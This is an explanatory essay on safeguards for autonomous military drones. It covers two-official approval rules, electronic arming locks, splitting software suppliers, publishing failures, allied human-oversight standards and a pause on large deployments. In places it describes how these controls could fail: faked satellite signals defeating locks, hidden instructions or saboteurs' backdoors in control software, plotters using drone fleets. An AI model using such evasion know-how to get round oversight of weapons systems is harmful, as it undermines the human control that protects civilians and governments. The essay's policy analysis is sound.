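To guard against a coup, a law could require two officials who do not answer to each other, such as a general and a judge, to approve the use of armed robots inside the United States. The rule would barely affect operations in a foreign war. It would slow the response to an emergency at home, such as a drone attack on an airport, so it would probably need an exception for defensive weapons, and plotters would try to stretch that exception.

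Officials could ignore a law, so engineers could also build the rule into the machines. Many American nuclear weapons have electronic locks that crews cannot open without a code from higher command. Drones could have a similar lock that prevented them from arming on American soil without two codes. But the lock would depend on the drone's navigation system, and an enemy that faked satellite signals might keep a drone over the Pacific from arming by making the system place it in the United States.

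If the Pentagon split the control software for 100,000 drones evenly among four suppliers instead of buying it all from one, an instruction hidden in one supplier's software could turn only about 25,000 drones against the US. That would still be enough for an attacker who needed only 10,000 to seize a capital. Drones from different companies also cooperate badly, as the Pentagon found with Replicator.

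Armies can also divide authority over a single strike. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, proposes that a second officer approve any AI-recommended strike above a set level of risk to civilians, within a time limit that each unit chooses in advance. This would catch some mistakes but hardly any plots, because both officers have the same commander.

Anyone can read a law and see who commands which units, but only inspectors with access to the code could tell whether the locks worked, and a skilled saboteur might hide a second way in. Congress could employ these inspectors, as long as the people being watched did not choose them.

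### Publishing failures

When an army reports its machines' failures, engineers know what to correct, and officials have a harder time claiming that each accident is the first. Admitting a failure promptly might also stop a crisis. In the imagined clash in the strait, an early message that one drone had a navigation fault could have given the southern leaders a reason to wait.

Reports could also make up for some of the weakness of testing. If the military used 50,000 drones in a month and one in 1,000 attacked the wrong thing, honest reporting would produce records of about 50 cases, far more than a test could find. The Cove's article suggests that each unit record the AI model, its confidence score, the evidence used to check the target and any doubts about the training data. DKI APCSS argues that such records can make it easier to hold a commander accountable, because human decisions under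 stress have always been hard to reconstruct. However, a one-way drone that is out of contact destroys its records when it strikes, unless it sends a last image.

The main military drawback of publishing a weapon's failures is that an enemy would learn what confuses it. The Pentagon could delay publication until engineers had fixed the fault, or publish the number and severity of failures without the causes. Outsiders can check such reports against local journalism, as they did with the drone strikes, but the dispute over the Obama-era figures showed how much officials can leave out by deciding who counts as a civilian. Findings from an independent office with access to the raw records would be more convincing than a longer official report.

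### What allies require

Allied governments have adopted their own standards, and The Cove's article compares those of the United States, Britain and NATO. Japan published a new standard on 27 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role*.

| | Standard | Source |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force | Directive 3000.09, 2023 |
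| Britain | Appropriate human oversight | Joint Service Publication 936, 2024 |
| NATO | Appropriate levels of judgment and care, with clear human responsibility | Principles adopted in 2021, revised in 2024 |
| Japan | "Humans bear ultimate command and responsibility" | Defense AI Vision, 2026 |

None of these phrases requires a person to approve each attack. Britain's wider policy does use the term "meaningful human control", which campaigners favor and Washington rejects. But the policy achieves that control through "context-appropriate" involvement, which leaves British officers to decide how much human involvement is appropriate in each situation. NATO's principles could hardly be much stricter than the American rules, because NATO decides by consensus and the United States is a member.

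Japan is the most restrictive of the four. Its earlier policy said only that "human involvement must be ensured", but in November the ministry added that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons outside human control, according to UA.News' *Japan publishes AI use rules for Self-Defense Forces*. It already had a procedure to support this, described in The Japan News' *Japan Govt Unveils Guidelines for Managing AI-Incorporated Defense Systems* (2025). Officials sort each project by risk, then conduct a legal and a technical review. They cancel research on any weapon that would choose its targets with no human involved, whereas American officials could approve the same weapon.

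The Japanese rule still allows a great deal of autonomy. The ministry plans to develop anti-ship missiles whose AI would let them exchange information in flight, work with decoys and jammers, and change course together, according to *Defense Ministry Eyes AI-Equipped Anti-Ship Missiles for Communication to Boost Deterrence* (The Japan News, 2025). The missiles could enter use in fiscal 2029 at the earliest. Some Japanese missiles can now fly more than 1,000 kilometers, so a target ship may move a long way after a person chooses it. Caution is also easier for Japan than for Ukraine, because Japan is not at war and has a powerful ally. Outsiders have little way to check the ministry's reviews. Jiji Press pointed out in 2025 that the ministry's own officials carry them out, and that the reviews depend on companies disclosing proprietary data.

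Differences between allies matter most when they fight together. The Cove's article describes a hypothetical Australian commander who has 90 seconds to decide whether to approve a strike recommended by another country's AI, and whose lawyer has 30 seconds to advise him. He asks whether they are working to their own standard or their partner's, and no published Australian doctrine covers this. A cautious country that uses a less cautious ally's software may end up with that ally's standard in practice.

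### Pausing the largest deployments

A pause would delay orders above a certain size, or the use of large formations that operate out of contact with their operators, until the military had tested the machines and worked out how to command them. With fewer machines, accidents would be smaller, a plotter would have less to seize, and less money would go to the factories that lower the price of already cheap weapons. Some people outside the peace movement also worry about the pace. A speaker quoted in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* said that the Pentagon is joining AI targeting to autonomous munitions at a pace that Directive 3000.09 "was not designed to contemplate".

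Petraeus has not joined them. He and Flanagan wrote in *The Pentagon could be about to make a $55 billion mistake* (2026) that the scale of the spending "should be applauded". They fear that the military will buy machines it does not know how to use, as it did with the Predator. Each Predator needed about 150 people to support it, and the Air Force took years to train them. Less than 2% of the $54.6 billion, or under $1.1 billion, would go to doctrine and integration, according to Small Wars Journal's *Petraeus* (2026). Petraeus and Flanagan want Congress to reserve at least 5%, or about $2.7 billion, for doctrine, training and force design. This would not slow anything down by itself, but it would pay for some of the work that a pause is meant to allow.

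A long pause would be harder to reverse than a short one, because small drone makers borrow against orders and could go bankrupt before buying resumed. Paying factories to stay ready and buying only enough drones for training and tests would preserve most of the industry, but the military would be short of drones if war came during the pause.

Outsiders could verify an American pause better than any other precaution, because budgets and most large contracts are public. They could not verify a Chinese pause, because China makes most of the world's civilian drones and satellite images don't show whether a factory is building them for photographers or for the army. A pause limited to target-selecting software would weaken deterrence less than a full pause, since the Pentagon could keep buying simple drones, but outsiders could not confirm it in either country.

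The largest American orders may be late anyway, because Congress seems unwilling to pass the package that contains nearly all the money. That package would also pay for the doctrine and training, so such a delay would not give the military the preparation that makes waiting worthwhile.
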